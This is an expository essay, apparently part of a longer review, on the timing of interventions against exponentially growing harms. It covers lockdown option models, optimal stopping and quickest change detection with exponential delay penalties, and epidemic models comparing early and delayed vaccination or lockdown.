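Quiggin made an exception for events planned some months ahead. Waiting would increase the organisers' losses if they had to cancel anyway, but it would keep open the option of going ahead. This fits his argument because an event can't spread the virus before it takes place, and the losses from cancelling later don't double every few days.

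One commenter objected that overreacting early would mean constantly reacting to crises, real and imagined, and would favour an interventionist government. The commenter asked what would have happened if the Americans had "just nuked Cuba" early in the missile crisis, and added that early overreactions are harder to reverse than people assume.

The Cuba example misses Quiggin's point, since he was defending measures that a government can reverse. A more serious worry is that the government may not reverse them on time. If a two-week closure of the bars lasts ten weeks in practice, the first instalment in the example costs 5 instead of 1. Acting now then has an expected cost of 6, and waiting for up to two doublings is better. Quiggin's argument therefore requires some reason to believe that the restrictions will end when they are no longer needed.

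The worry about perpetual crisis is partly about how often threats turn out to be real. If only 2% of similar alarms are real, even a closure that costs 1 is worthwhile only if the answer will take about four doublings to arrive. Another commenter replied that nobody sensible wanted to overreact to everything, and that exponentially growing threats were a special kind of crisis. But the official still has to judge whether this threat is growing exponentially.

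By May 2020 many governments were deciding when to lift restrictions. Boyer and Gravel (2020), in *Looking at the Management of the COVID-19 Lockdown*, described the lockdown as a sequence of options: first imposing it, then partly lifting it, then lifting it further or tightening it again, depending on the virus. They noted that deaths and economic losses were both irreversible, and argued that policy reversals would probably reflect good use of these options, not incompetence. That is possible, but a government that reopened carelessly would also have to reverse course, so a reversal alone doesn't show whether a government used its options well.

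### Lockdown as an option on a vaccine

Quiggin's argument is about learning whether restrictions are necessary. *Lockdowns as Options* (van Wijnbergen, 2022) examines how restrictions can also keep people alive until a better remedy exists. Even if a lockdown only postpones infections, it gives more people a chance to live long enough to be vaccinated, if a vaccine ever comes.

In the simplest version of the model, a lockdown saves nobody if no effective vaccine arrives, because the same number of people die eventually. If π is the probability that an effective vaccine arrives, and the shares of the population still alive at that point are a with a lockdown and b without one, the expected share of lives saved is

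π(a − b)

A fuller version adds an epidemic in which each infected person initially infects three others, and a vaccine that arrives on day 320 if it arrives at all. By that day, 1.9% of the population has died without a lockdown, compared with 0.8% with repeated lockdowns. From past vaccine projects, van Wijnbergen estimates π, the chance of an effective vaccine, at 2.7% to 3.8%. Putting the upper figure and these deaths into the simple formula gives about 42 lives saved per 100,000 people. If the chance were 50%, the formula would give 550 lives saved.

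In the fuller version, lockdowns also save lives without a vaccine, because fewer people catch the virus before the epidemic ends. The vaccine option makes up about 10% of the total value of lockdown when an effective vaccine is unlikely, and nearly 80% when one is certain. The case for a lockdown therefore becomes stronger as a vaccine becomes more likely and closer. As in the canal example, the prospect of news is a reason to postpone what is irreversible. That meant holding off on the canal, but here it favors acting, because deaths are irreversible and a lockdown postpones them.

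The model doesn't show that a lockdown was worthwhile. Van Wijnbergen acknowledges in the 2021 version of the paper that it leaves out interactions with the economy and uncertainty about when a vaccine would arrive. The 320 days are based on the date the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was approved, which nobody could have known in March 2020. If a vaccine had taken three years, governments would have had to keep people uninfected for much longer to give them the same chance of getting it, and the model includes no economic cost for those extra years.

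## How much evidence should one demand when delay costs grow exponentially?

In the examples so far, the official waits for a fixed time and then learns the truth. But evidence usually arrives gradually, so the official has to decide each day whether to act or keep waiting. Choosing the best moment to stop observing and act is called an optimal stopping problem.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a simple rule for when to postpone a loss. If the loss grows at rate γ_L and the person facing it discounts the future at rate γ_G, delay changes its present value at rate γ_L − γ_G. The person should therefore postpone the loss as long as its growth rate is below their discount rate.

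If the loss's growth rate and the discount rate are both constant, the answer is either to act now or never to act. The official's outbreak grows by 19% a day, while discount rates are usually a few per cent a year, so the official should act now. If a loss always grows more slowly than the discount rate, the answer is never to act, which Tannira and Bettencourt call a "ruinous course" familiar from runaway debt.

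Under this rule, a finite wait makes sense only if the loss's growth rate rises over time. If that rate starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year, someone who discounts at 4% should take the loss after four years. An S-curve's growth rate falls instead, so it can't justify a finite wait in this way. But officials can still have a good reason to wait a few days, because they may learn that they needn't act at all.

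### Learning while the harm grows

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how long that reason lasts. A threat is either real or false, with initial odds o of being real. A false threat is exposed at rate λ, so a λ of 0.1 per day means about a 10% chance of exposure each day. A real threat is never shown to be false, and its harm grows as H(t) = H₀·e^(rt). Acting stops all further harm at an unrecoverable cost K. There is no discounting.

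Suppose nobody has exposed the threat by day t, and let p be the probability that it is real. Waiting a little longer saves K if the threat turns out to be false, which is worth λ(1 − p)K per day. If the threat is real, waiting adds harm at rate r·H(t), at an expected cost of p·r·H(t) per day. The official should wait while

λ(1 − p)K > p·r·H(t)

Every day without an exposure makes the threat more credible. A false threat goes unexposed until day t with probability e^(−λt), so the odds that the threat is real rise to o·e^(λt). Dividing the condition by 1 − p and substituting these odds gives

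λK > r·H₀·o·e^((r+λ)t)

The right-hand side keeps rising, so once waiting stops being worthwhile it never becomes worthwhile again. The best day to act is

t* = ln[λK/(r·H₀·o)]/(r + λ)

or day zero if this is negative.

Suppose acting costs K = 100, the initial harm is H₀ = 1, and the odds that the threat is real are o = 1/9 (a 10% chance). If the threat is false, evidence showing this arrives at a rate of λ = 0.1 a day. If the harm doubles every four days, the official should wait about 23 days before acting. Waiting has an expected cost of about 24, compared with 100 for acting at once, because the official will probably learn in that time that the threat is false. If the harm doubles every two days, the best wait is only about 12 days.

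The condition also implies that the official should act once the evidence brings the odds that the threat is real to λK/(r·H(t)). These required odds halve each time the harm doubles, as the table shows for the four-day doubling time.

| Day | Harm if the threat is real | Probability that it is real | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 98% |
| 8 | 4 | 20% | 94% |
| 16 | 16 | 35% | 78% |
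| 20 | 32 | 45% | 64% |
| 24 | 64 | 55% | 47% |

Requiring 98% certainty is right on day 0 but much too strict on day 24. An official should act when the threat is 28% likely to be real if the doubling time is two days, and 52% likely if it is four days.

Faster learning doesn't always justify a longer wait. With a four-day doubling time, the best wait rises from about 9 days when λ is 0.001 to a maximum of about 25 days when λ is around 0.04, then falls to 23 days at 0.1 and 12 days at 0.5. When λ is 0.001, the official has learned almost nothing after 9 days, but acts because further waiting would teach too little to be worth the harm. When λ is 0.5, the official acts after 12 days because a threat that nobody has shown to be false by then is 97% likely to be real.

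The wait depends on the logarithms of the cost of acting and the initial harm, so even large changes in either have a modest effect. Making control ten times as expensive lengthens the 23-day wait by only about eight days, and starting with ten times as much harm shortens it by the same amount.

The growth rate matters much more, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. If the harm doubles every two days but the official believes it doubles every four, the official waits 23 days instead of 12, and the expected cost is nearly 300 instead of 43. If the harm doubles every four days but the official believes it doubles every two, the official acts after 12 days instead of 23, and the expected cost rises only from 24 to 37. An official who can't tell which doubling time is right should plan for the shorter one.

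The long waits also depend on the cost of control staying at 100. On day 0, there is a 9% chance that waiting another day will save the whole cost. If that cost rises by more than about 9% a day, perhaps because protective equipment is quickly getting more expensive, the official should act at once. A point of no return also shortens the wait. If the harm became ruinous and unstoppable once it reached 20, the official would have to act by day 17, when the threat would still be less than 40% likely to be real.

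### When delay makes action less useful

Delay can also raise the standard of evidence. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, a computer system that decides how long to calculate before recommending a medical treatment. In one example, a patient has either a life-threatening breathing problem, which requires dangerous ventilation, or a minor reaction that will probably pass.

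Suppose ventilation does harm C to a patient who doesn't need it and brings a benefit B to one who does. Doctors should ventilate if the probability p of the serious condition satisfies pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + B)

If the treatment's harm, C, is 1 and its benefit, B, is 9, the threshold is 10%. If delay reduces the benefit to 4, the threshold rises to 20%, because the treatment is just as dangerous but does less good. Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds in the urgent version of the case. In a less urgent version, it continued for 40 seconds, which was long enough to prove that ventilation was the wrong choice.

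This is the reverse of the outbreak model, where the required probability falls over time. The models differ in how much harm late action can still prevent. An official who stops an exponentially growing outbreak later prevents more new cases per day, though more cases have already occurred, whereas a doctor who treats a dying patient later prevents less harm.

For any harm curve, the odds the official should demand in the outbreak model equal λK divided by the rate at which harm is added. On an S-curve, that rate is highest at the inflection point, so the required odds fall until then and rise afterwards. The exponential rule of steadily relaxing the standard of evidence therefore no longer applies after that point.

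### Shiryaev's problem

In the outbreak model, the threat is either real or false from the start. Officials who monitor routine data have a different problem, because the outbreak may not have begun yet. Mathematicians call this *quickest change detection*. The data follow one pattern until an unknown time ν and another afterwards, and the observer has to choose when to raise the alarm. Albert Shiryaev solved a standard version in the 1960s (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*).

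If the alarm comes at time T, Shiryaev's criterion is to minimise

P(T < ν) + c·E[(T − ν)⁺]

The first term is the probability of a false alarm. In the second, (T − ν)⁺ is the delay between the change and the alarm, or zero if the alarm comes before the change, and E denotes the average. Each false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and each day of delay a penalty of c, so the penalty for delay is linear.

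Shiryaev assumed that the change has the same probability ρ of happening on each day, given that it hasn't happened yet. The best rule is then to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has happened reaches a fixed threshold. Each day the observer updates the odds with the formula

new odds = L·(old odds + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

where L is how many times likelier today's data are after the change than before it. If the old odds are 1:9, ρ is 1% and today's count is three times likelier during an outbreak, the probability of an outbreak rises from 10% to 27%.

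The threshold for raising an alarm can be low. In *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, Liang (2026) calculates it for a continuous version of the problem in which changes arrive at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time. If a unit of delay does half as much harm as a false alarm, the observer should raise the alarm when the probability that the change has occurred reaches 17%. The threshold falls to 7% if the harms are equal, and to 1% if a unit of delay does five times as much harm. Because the observer stops exactly at the threshold, about 83% of alarms in the first case will be false. A warning system can therefore be well designed even if most of its alarms are false.

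Liang also proves that a larger penalty for delay never makes the best time to raise the alarm later, whatever the data show. The theorem covers exponential penalties too, if the data contain enough information to track how long the change may have gone unnoticed.

### Poor's exponential penalty

Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, replaced Shiryaev's linear penalty with one that compounds. If d is the number of observations from the change to the alarm, the penalty is

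(β^d − 1)/(β − 1)

With β = 2, the penalty for detecting the change after one, two or three observations is 1, 3 or 7, because each further observation adds twice as much as the last. As β approaches 1, the penalty becomes linear in the delay. If a harm doubles every four days and there is one observation a day, β is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19.

Poor solved the problem under two criteria. Under the Bayesian criterion, as in Shiryaev's problem, the observer balances false alarms against the average penalty. Under the second, the observer has no probabilities for when the change will happen, and minimises the worst-case average penalty while keeping the average time between false alarms above a set minimum.

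The best worst-case rule is a small change to CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a standard test from factory quality control. CUSUM keeps a running total of ln L, the logarithm of how strongly each observation favours a change, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and sounds an alarm when it passes a threshold. Halme and Koivunen give Poor's version as

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁) + ln L + ln β

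The observer adds ln β at every step, regardless of the data. For a four-day doubling time, ln β is 0.173 a day, which equals the growth rate r. Adding it has the same effect as multiplying the evidence for an outbreak by 1.19 every day, or doubling it every four days. Similarly, in the outbreak model, the odds the official should demand halved each time the harm doubled.

Poor found that ordinary CUSUM can be "arbitrarily unfavorable" compared with this rule. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson (2016) explain in *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* that this happens when the delay penalty accumulates too fast relative to the information that distinguishes the two patterns.

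A rule with a short average delay can still lead to infinite expected harm. Suppose a surveillance system has a 10% chance of detecting an outbreak each day, for an average delay of ten days. Each day, the chance that the outbreak is still undetected shrinks by a factor of 0.9, while the harm grows by a factor of 1.19. The product of these factors is 1.07, so each further day adds more to the expected harm than the day before, and the total grows without limit. The total is finite only if the daily chance of detection is above 16%. Real outbreaks eventually run out of people to infect, so the expected harm is very large rather than infinite. Rare long delays can still account for most of it, which makes average detection time a poor measure of a warning system for anything that grows exponentially.

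### How the alarm threshold moves

In continuous time, the Bayesian version has a more explicit solution. Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, minimised

P(T < ν) + c·E[e^(α(T−ν)⁺) − 1]

where α is the growth rate of the penalty.

An old outbreak is worse than a new one, so the observer should consider when the change may have happened as well as how probable it is. *Weighted odds* do this by multiplying the probability of each possible starting date by e raised to α times the days since then. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an outbreak has begun and, if it has, it began eight days ago. The ordinary odds are 1:9. With a four-day doubling time, the weight is 4 and the weighted odds are 4:9. The best rule is to raise the alarm when the weighted odds reach a fixed threshold.

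A faster-growing penalty lowers that threshold. Beibel gives an approximate formula for the threshold when c is small. With a change rate of 0.05 a day and the same clarity of signal as in Liang's example, the threshold is about 2.3/c when the penalty doubles every four days and 0.77/c when it doubles every two. Halving the doubling time thus lowers the threshold by about two-thirds. The weighted odds also climb faster, which makes the alarm come even earlier.

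Gapeev and Shiryaev (2010), in *Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes*, find a lower limit that is easier to interpret. The observer should never raise the alarm while the weighted odds are below

ρ/(cα)

where ρ is now the rate at which changes arrive. If no change has happened, waiting a moment gives it a chance to happen, and the alarm would then be correct. If one has happened, waiting adds to the penalty. The limit is the point where these effects balance. It halves when α doubles, though the best threshold can be higher because the observer also learns by waiting.

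Beibel, like Gapeev and Shiryaev, compares only rules with finite expected costs. This excludes slow rules like the surveillance system above, but it doesn't limit how fast the penalty can grow. In Beibel's model, the best rule has a finite expected cost at every growth rate, because the weights make the observer increasingly suspicious of an outbreak that might have started long ago.

These models describe data that fluctuate continuously, but health officials often watch for events such as new hospital admissions. In *Poisson Disorder Problem with Exponential Penalty for Delay* (2006), Bayraktar and Dayanik solved the corresponding problem for a change in how often random events occur. They argue that an exponential penalty suits financial applications because investment growth compounds. According to Gapeev and Shiryaev, Poor's approach also works here because the weighted odds still contain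 everything the observer needs.

### The race between learning and growth

Someone who insists on very few false alarms has to wait longer for evidence, and a standard result in quickest detection shows how much longer. If false alarms come once every γ observations on average, and each observation after the change supplies an average amount of information I, then detection takes at least about ln γ/I observations, as Halme and Koivunen explain. (I is the average of ln L after the change, and the result is accurate when γ is large.) During that time, a harm that grows at rate r multiplies by roughly

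e^(r·ln γ/I) = γ^(r/I)

The important quantity is r/I, the growth rate of the harm divided by the rate of learning. Suppose the official sees one count a day, and an outbreak raises it by one standard deviation of its normal fluctuation. Then I is 0.5. If the official accepts one false alarm every 1,000 days, detection takes about 14 days, during which the harm from an outbreak that doubles every four days grows elevenfold. If the official accepts one every 100 days, detection takes about nine days and the harm grows fivefold. If the outbreak raises the count by only half a standard deviation, I falls to 0.125. Detection with one false alarm every 1,000 days then takes 55 days, and the harm grows more than 14,000-fold.

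In that last case, Poor's rule shows that the official learns too slowly to keep up with the growing cost of delay. Normal data lower the running total by an average of 0.125 a day, but the official adds 0.173 a day for growth, so the total drifts upwards even if there is no outbreak. An official with only these data would have to raise the alarm from time to time as a precaution, so it would make more sense to look for better data.

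These calculations assume that an outbreak shifts the average count once, to a new constant level. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) point out in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* that the average count grows approximately exponentially in the early phase of a new epidemic wave. Learning then speeds up too, because in their example with normally distributed data, the information in each observation is proportional to the square of the excess over the normal count. Suppose the normal count equals one standard deviation and the average count doubles every four days once the wave begins. A count on day 8 then contains nine times as much information as one on day 4, and a count on day 12 contains 49 times as much. The total information passes ln 1,000 on day 8, when the count has only quadrupled.

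A few more days of exponential growth can turn a doubtful signal into an obvious one, which is a real argument for waiting. The argument holds only if officials see the growth as it happens. If patients take two weeks to reach hospital, or laboratories have run out of tests, the harm can grow without the evidence growing with it.

Collecting more data today doesn't always replace waiting. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments*, study a planner who can help only a few people, such as a hospital with too few monitored beds. Waiting helps the planner identify those at highest risk, but they are also the most likely to become too ill to save in the meantime. After two periods of observation, 29 of the 30 settings had two possible populations that would produce identical data but require different intervention dates, so observing more people for the same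 time could not tell them apart. After four periods, this remained true of three settings. But in most cases where the observations identified the best date, that date had already passed. The planner can use that knowledge for the next group of patients, but not for the first.

### What the rules take as known

To use Shiryaev's or Poor's rule exactly, an official has to know how the data behave both before and after the change. Liang and colleagues think it reasonable to estimate the earlier pattern accurately, but note that people rarely know the later one completely. This is a serious problem for an unfamiliar infection, because nobody has seen the later pattern. Liang and colleagues' method lets the official estimate some of that pattern's features along the way, but it requires a family of possible patterns to choose from.

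The Bayesian rules also require a probability distribution for when the change will happen. A constant daily probability suits an accident better than a flu season. *Bayesian Sequential Detection with Phase-Distributed Change Time and Nonlinear Penalty* (2010) extends Poor's problem to a wider class of distributions. The official must also know how fast the penalty grows and how it compares with the cost of a false alarm. An exponential penalty is wrong for a harm that levels off. *Compound Poisson Disorder Problems with Nonlinear Detection Delay Penalty Cost Functions* (Dayanik, 2010) allows the penalty to be a more general smooth function of the delay.

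Shiryaev's and Poor's criteria both penalize an alarm one day too early as much as one a year too early. That seems too harsh on an official who closes the schools the day before an outbreak begins. Halme and Koivunen describe an alternative in which the penalty is larger the earlier the premature alarm is. Under some conditions, a probability threshold is still the best rule.

Finally, the model assumes that the penalty stops growing as soon as the alarm sounds. In practice, a city may need ten days to hire tracers and close schools, and an outbreak that doubles every four days grows 5.7-fold in that time. Each day of delay before the alarm then adds 5.7 times as much to the penalty as the official would estimate from the outbreak's size that day, so the official should act on correspondingly weaker evidence.

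## What do epidemic models say about the best moment to intervene?

Shiryaev's and Poor's rules represent an outbreak as a stream of data and a penalty that grows with delay. Epidemic models simulate the spread, so they can include outbreaks that die out by chance and measures that only partly work. Two of these models lead to opposite conclusions about when to act. The best day to start is day 40 on average in one, while in the other the government should lock down almost as soon as the first people are infected.

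Both build on the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed, the last group being those who have recovered or died. Suppose each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is susceptible, and leaves the infected group at rate γ a day. Then

R = β/γ and r = β − γ

where r is the early growth rate.

### Waiting on a thousand farms

Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, simulated a livestock disease that starts on one of 1,000 farms. The transmission rate β is 0.15 per day and the removal rate γ is 0.1 per day, so R is 1.5 and infections double about every 14 days at first. The government can vaccinate healthy herds only once, and must choose the day and the number of farms. Losing a farm to the disease costs 1, vaccinating one costs 0.8, and the government aims to minimize the average total cost.

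Each possible starting day for vaccination was tested in 100,000 simulated outbreaks, with the planner estimating R from the infections seen so far. Starting on day 40 gave the lowest average cost.

There are two possible reasons for such a long wait. The outbreak might fade out, making vaccination unnecessary, and the planner might learn R more precisely and so choose a better number of farms to vaccinate. Thompson and colleagues tested each reason separately. When they counted only outbreaks that would last more than 50 days without control, the best day to vaccinate was day 28, so learning alone justified a delay. When they restored the short outbreaks but gave the planner the exact value of R, the best day was day 30, so the chance of fade-out alone also justified a delay. The two delays don't add up to 58 days because the planner can watch for fade-out and learn about R at the same time.

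The separation isn't perfect, because the planner in the first test doesn't know that the outbreak will last. Some of the 28 days may therefore still reflect the chance that it will fade. A fourth case, with lasting outbreaks and a known R, would have helped to show how many.

By a rough calculation with R at 1.5, vaccinating a third of the farms on the first day is worse than never vaccinating, because an outbreak that starts on one farm fades out by itself two times in three. The government has to vaccinate that many farms to bring R down to 1, which costs about 267. An uncontrolled major epidemic reaches about 58% of farms and costs about 583, but it happens only one time in three, so never vaccinating costs about 194 on average.

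By day 40, about 63% of outbreaks have ended by themselves. An outbreak that is still going then has a 91% chance of becoming a major epidemic, so the government would learn little more about whether it will die out by waiting longer. The outbreak is also still small at that point, with about 20 infected farms on average.

This depends heavily on the price of the vaccine. If vaccinating a herd cost a tenth as much as losing it, vaccinating a third of the farms on the first day would cost 33 and be far better than never vaccinating. Waiting a little might be better still, but the gain would be much smaller.

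### The Control Smart Algorithm

An average over 100,000 outbreaks doesn't tell a government what to do about the one it faces. For that, Thompson and colleagues designed the Control Smart Algorithm, which the government runs again on each day when it could act:

1. Use the data so far to work out how likely each value of R is.
2. Choose a possible vaccination date, draw one value of R from that distribution, and simulate the outbreak from its present state up to the date.
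3. Estimate R again from the real and simulated data together, and find the number of farms to vaccinate that gives the lowest expected cost.
4. Continue the simulation until the outbreak ends, and record the total cost.
5. Repeat this many times for today and for every later date, and average the costs for each date.
6. Vaccinate today if today has the lowest average cost. Otherwise wait until the next decision day and start again with the new data.

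The third step lets the algorithm account for the value of learning. If it used today's estimate of R for every future date, it would model a planner with six weeks of data as knowing no more than one with a single day's, and would leave out much of the benefit of waiting.

A decision to wait doesn't commit the government to any particular date. In one simulated outbreak with weekly decisions, the algorithm recommended waiting on days 1, 8, 15 and 22, and vaccinating on day 29.

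Thompson and colleagues compared the algorithm with three simpler rules, which start vaccination after 15 days, once eight farms have ever been infected, or once seven farms are currently infected. They had first found that these thresholds were the best for each rule. In a million simulated outbreaks per strategy, the algorithm had a lower average cost than any of the three rules. It also led to fewer major outbreaks, and those that occurred cost less on average.

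The algorithm's lower average cost isn't surprising, because it minimises that cost using the same kind of model that generates the outbreaks. The simpler rules also fix in advance how many farms to vaccinate, whereas the algorithm adjusts the number to the data, so some of its advantage may come from vaccinating a better number of farms rather than choosing a better day.

The average also doesn't show that, when an outbreak did become expensive, costs were more concentrated at the top of the range under the algorithm than under the other strategies. Thompson and colleagues therefore suggest that a government that mainly fears a catastrophe might minimise something other than the average. They also assume in their main tests that the government sees every infection and is unsure only about the infection rate, which is optimistic for a new disease.

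### Lockdown early or never

Huberts and Thijssen (2023), in *Optimal timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions during an epidemic*, treat a lockdown as two linked options, one to impose it and another to lift it. In a fuller version, the government can repeat the sequence. Their parameters are chosen to resemble Covid-19 in Britain, scaled down to a population of 500. An infection lasts ten days on average, and R is 3 normally and 1.5 in lockdown, so early in the epidemic infections double about every 3.5 days without a lockdown and every 14 days with one.

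Each infected person costs £4,000 a day and the lockdown costs £18,840 a day. Starting the lockdown costs another £2 million, for things like new rules and equipment for working at home. That is a very large sum for 500 people, as much as 106 days of lockdown.

To find the best policy, Huberts and Thijssen worked backwards from the end of the epidemic. For every possible number of infected and recovered people, they compared the cost of imposing or lifting a lockdown now with the expected cost of keeping the current policy. Under the best policy, the government imposes a lockdown soon after the first infections and keeps it until few people are infected or few are left to infect. If the government discovers the epidemic when many people are already infected, it never locks down.

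Some arithmetic with their figures shows why. An epidemic with an R of 3 eventually infects about 94% of people, compared with 58% if R is 1.5. A lockdown from the start would therefore prevent about 180 infections, worth about £7.2 million. Subtracting the £2 million entry cost leaves enough to pay for about nine months of lockdown. If 200 people are already infected, a lockdown would prevent only about 70 infections, worth £2.8 million, which leaves enough after the entry cost for about six weeks.

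The finding that a late lockdown is never worthwhile depends partly on the assumed cost of infections. When Huberts and Thijssen doubled the daily cost of each infected person once 150 people were infected, to represent full hospitals, a lockdown became worthwhile in some of the late cases. But no lockdown was worthwhile if too many infections kept arriving from abroad.

In this model, a lockdown is worthwhile in fewer situations when the virus is more infectious, because the epidemic moves through the population sooner and leaves less time to recover the cost of starting the lockdown. The government therefore has to find the outbreak even earlier for a lockdown to be worthwhile.

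Even here, waiting is best when hardly anyone is infected, because the outbreak may die out on its own. With R at 3, that happens a third of the time if one person is infected but only 4% of the time if three are, so this reason to wait soon disappears. But Huberts and Thijssen also treat each of the model's 500 people as 0.2% of a country's population, or about 127,000 people in Britain. On that scale, ten cases are a far smaller outbreak than any in the model. The result therefore supports acting quickly against an established epidemic more than it supports locking down a city over ten cases.

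Huberts and Thijssen also tested whether a government should begin with milder measures, such as social distancing. In their main example, these reduce R to 2 and cost half as much a day as a full lockdown. The government should go straight to a full lockdown, but may use the milder measures when easing out of it. Starting either one costs £2 million, and switching between them is free, so once the government has paid, it has reason to use the stronger measure while there are the most infections to prevent.

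Adding a cost for moving from mild measures to a full lockdown made little difference. But in these tests, starting mild measures always cost at least as much as starting a full lockdown. The result therefore doesn't count against Quiggin's proposal to close bars and cinemas for two weeks, which relied on the first step being cheap and easy to reverse.

### Habits, backlash and fatigue

*Learning versus habit formation* (Bandyopadhyay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a lockdown teaches people habits, such as keeping their distance, that continue to reduce harm after it ends. An early lockdown starts those habits sooner. But it also keeps the government from seeing how the disease would have spread without it, so the government may never learn whether the lockdown was necessary.

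The model has three periods, and the last continues until a vaccine or treatment arrives. The disease is either dangerous, with R above 1, or mild, with R below 1. In each of the first two periods, the government receives a signal about which type it is, and the signal is correct with probability p. The government can then impose a lockdown, but it learns nothing while the lockdown is in force. A lockdown damages the economy and provokes a public backlash, and the backlash is larger when the disease is less likely to be dangerous.

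With the figures in the main example, if the signals are no better than a coin toss, the government should lock down in the first period if the disease is at least 45% likely to be dangerous. The threshold is higher in the second period, at 54%, because the habits then have one less period to reduce harm. As the signals become more accurate, waiting for the next one becomes more valuable, so the first threshold rises. It overtakes the second when the signals are right about 72% of the time.

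A damaging lockdown raises both thresholds, but it raises the first by less, and the difference is larger when habits are strong. A country that would suffer badly from a lockdown should therefore be reluctant to impose one, but if it does, it has more reason to act early.

The model is less useful for judging how much harm delay does during exponential growth. It assumes that a dangerous disease does the same harm in each period if nobody acts, whereas the harm from a growing outbreak would compound. Including that growth would increase the harm from waiting for the second signal. The model also assumes that a lockdown stops all learning, which overstates the information lost by locking down early, since hospitals would still collect data. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and they expect the same trade-off without it.

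In March 2020, British officials worried that compliance would fade instead of becoming a habit. *Behavioral Fatigue* recounts that Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, warned that people would get tired if restrictions started too early. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues discuss this concern, but their model doesn't include a gradual decline in compliance. If compliance does fade, people could stop following an early lockdown before infections peak.

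Acting early can still be better when people tire of isolating. *Modelling COVID-19 outbreaks in USA with distinct testing, lockdown speed and fatigue* models fatigue as the rate at which people stop isolating. A rapid lockdown with slow fatigue produced the fewest cases, and a delayed lockdown led to roughly ten times as many. This strongly supports locking down quickly if fatigue is slow, but a government that expects people to stop isolating within weeks can't assume the same benefit.

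### When better tools arrive

The best early measure may also change as an outbreak develops. *Balancing economic and epidemiological interventions in the early stages of pathogen emergence* (Dobson, Ricci and colleagues, 2023) combines an epidemic model with an economic one to compare lockdown, testing and isolation. It separates people who are infectious but have no symptoms yet from those who are visibly ill. The distinction matters because a disease that spreads for a week before symptoms appear is much harder to contain by isolating the sick.

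If lockdown is the only tool, it leads to better health and a better economy than doing nothing, and delaying it makes both worse, according to a summary in Medical Xpress (2023). Once reliable tests are widely available, random testing is better than a lockdown. Tracing the contacts of infected people, testing them and isolating those who are infected is better still, because uninfected contacts can go back to work. Where tests are scarce or expensive, a lockdown may still be the best choice.

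In the model, locking down quickly and then switching to testing once it is available works better than waiting for tests before acting. The lockdown prevents infections during the wait, as in van Wijnbergen's vaccine model.

Two simulations from 2026 also find that early measures reduce infections. *Evaluating the Impact of Epidemic Control via State-Dependent Markovian Switching Modeling* (2026) compares strict measures that begin after about three weeks on average with strict measures that begin after 20. Starting earlier reduces the average number of infections from 33.5 to 21.8. It shortens the average outbreak only from 14.4 weeks to 13.0, partly because many outbreaks end before the later measures would begin.

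*From Urban Mobility to Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) compares lockdowns with different start dates and lengths in a first wave of Covid-19. The early lockdown lowers the main peak, while a longer one mainly affects the period after the peak. The early lockdown also causes a larger loss of activity, so the best date depends on how much weight that loss is given relative to the infections avoided.

### Why the models disagree

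| Model | Early growth | What waiting can gain | Control | Best timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | Doubles in 14 days | Fade-out and a better estimate of R | One round of vaccination | Day 40 on average |
| Huberts and Thijssen | Doubles in 3.5 days | Fade-out, while very few are infected | Repeatable lockdown with a high entry cost | Soon after the first infections, or never |
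| Bandyopadhyay and colleagues | No compounding | A better idea of whether R is above 1 | Lockdown for one or two periods | Early if habits are strong, later if signals are accurate |
| Dobson and colleagues | – | Better tools, if they arrive | Lockdown, testing and tracing | Quickly, then change tools |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring time in days. In the farm model, 40 days is just under three doublings, which take only ten days in Huberts and Thijssen's model. If the government in their model waited 40 days, infections would grow about 3,000-fold, provided there were enough people to infect.

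The farm model gives some evidence that the best time to intervene depends on how fast the disease spreads. When Thompson and colleagues tested their simpler rules, they drew R at random between 0 and 5 instead of fixing it at 1.5. At an R of 3, the outbreak doubles every 3.5 days, as in the lockdown model. The best fixed starting date across these outbreaks was day 15. Speed may not explain the whole difference, because other things also changed, such as a fifth of the outbreaks being unable to grow.

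The government in Huberts and Thijssen's model hardly waits at all, partly because of growth speed and partly because it has less to learn. It knows R exactly, whereas on the farms the need to estimate R was enough by itself to justify waiting four weeks. Huberts and Thijssen expect that imperfect knowledge of the number of infections wouldn't change their policy much, because immediate action is best when the first cases appear. But that result comes from a model in which the government already knows R, so it may not hold for a new disease.

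The government's decision also differs. It gets only one chance to vaccinate farms, so if it underestimates R, it can't vaccinate more of them later. The lockdown has a fixed strength in the basic model, and in the fuller version the government can lift it and impose it again. Learning is less valuable when the government doesn't have to choose the size of the intervention and can correct a mistake more easily.

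In the canal example, a sunk cost was a reason to wait. The entry cost of a lockdown makes it harder to correct, but a larger entry cost means that a lockdown is worthwhile in fewer outbreaks. The government still has to impose it early or not at all, because a lockdown has fewer infections left to prevent as the epidemic spreads, whereas a canal would bring much the same benefits if the government built it next year. Huberts and Thijssen contrast their result with a similar model by Federico and Ferrari that has no switching costs. In that model, the government continually adjusts its measures, and immediate lockdown isn't best.

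The best moment to intervene also depends on whether the cost of control varies with the number of infections. In *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics*, Pugliese Carratelli, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked for the best policy under different kinds of cost. If control costs a certain amount per infected person, as isolation and treatment do, waiting for cases to rise has no advantage. The best policy is to hold control at one level until the population is near herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for infections to fall without control. A rule that starts control only above a threshold number of infections can cost several times as much, but it does almost as well if the threshold is very low, because infections then grow exponentially only briefly.

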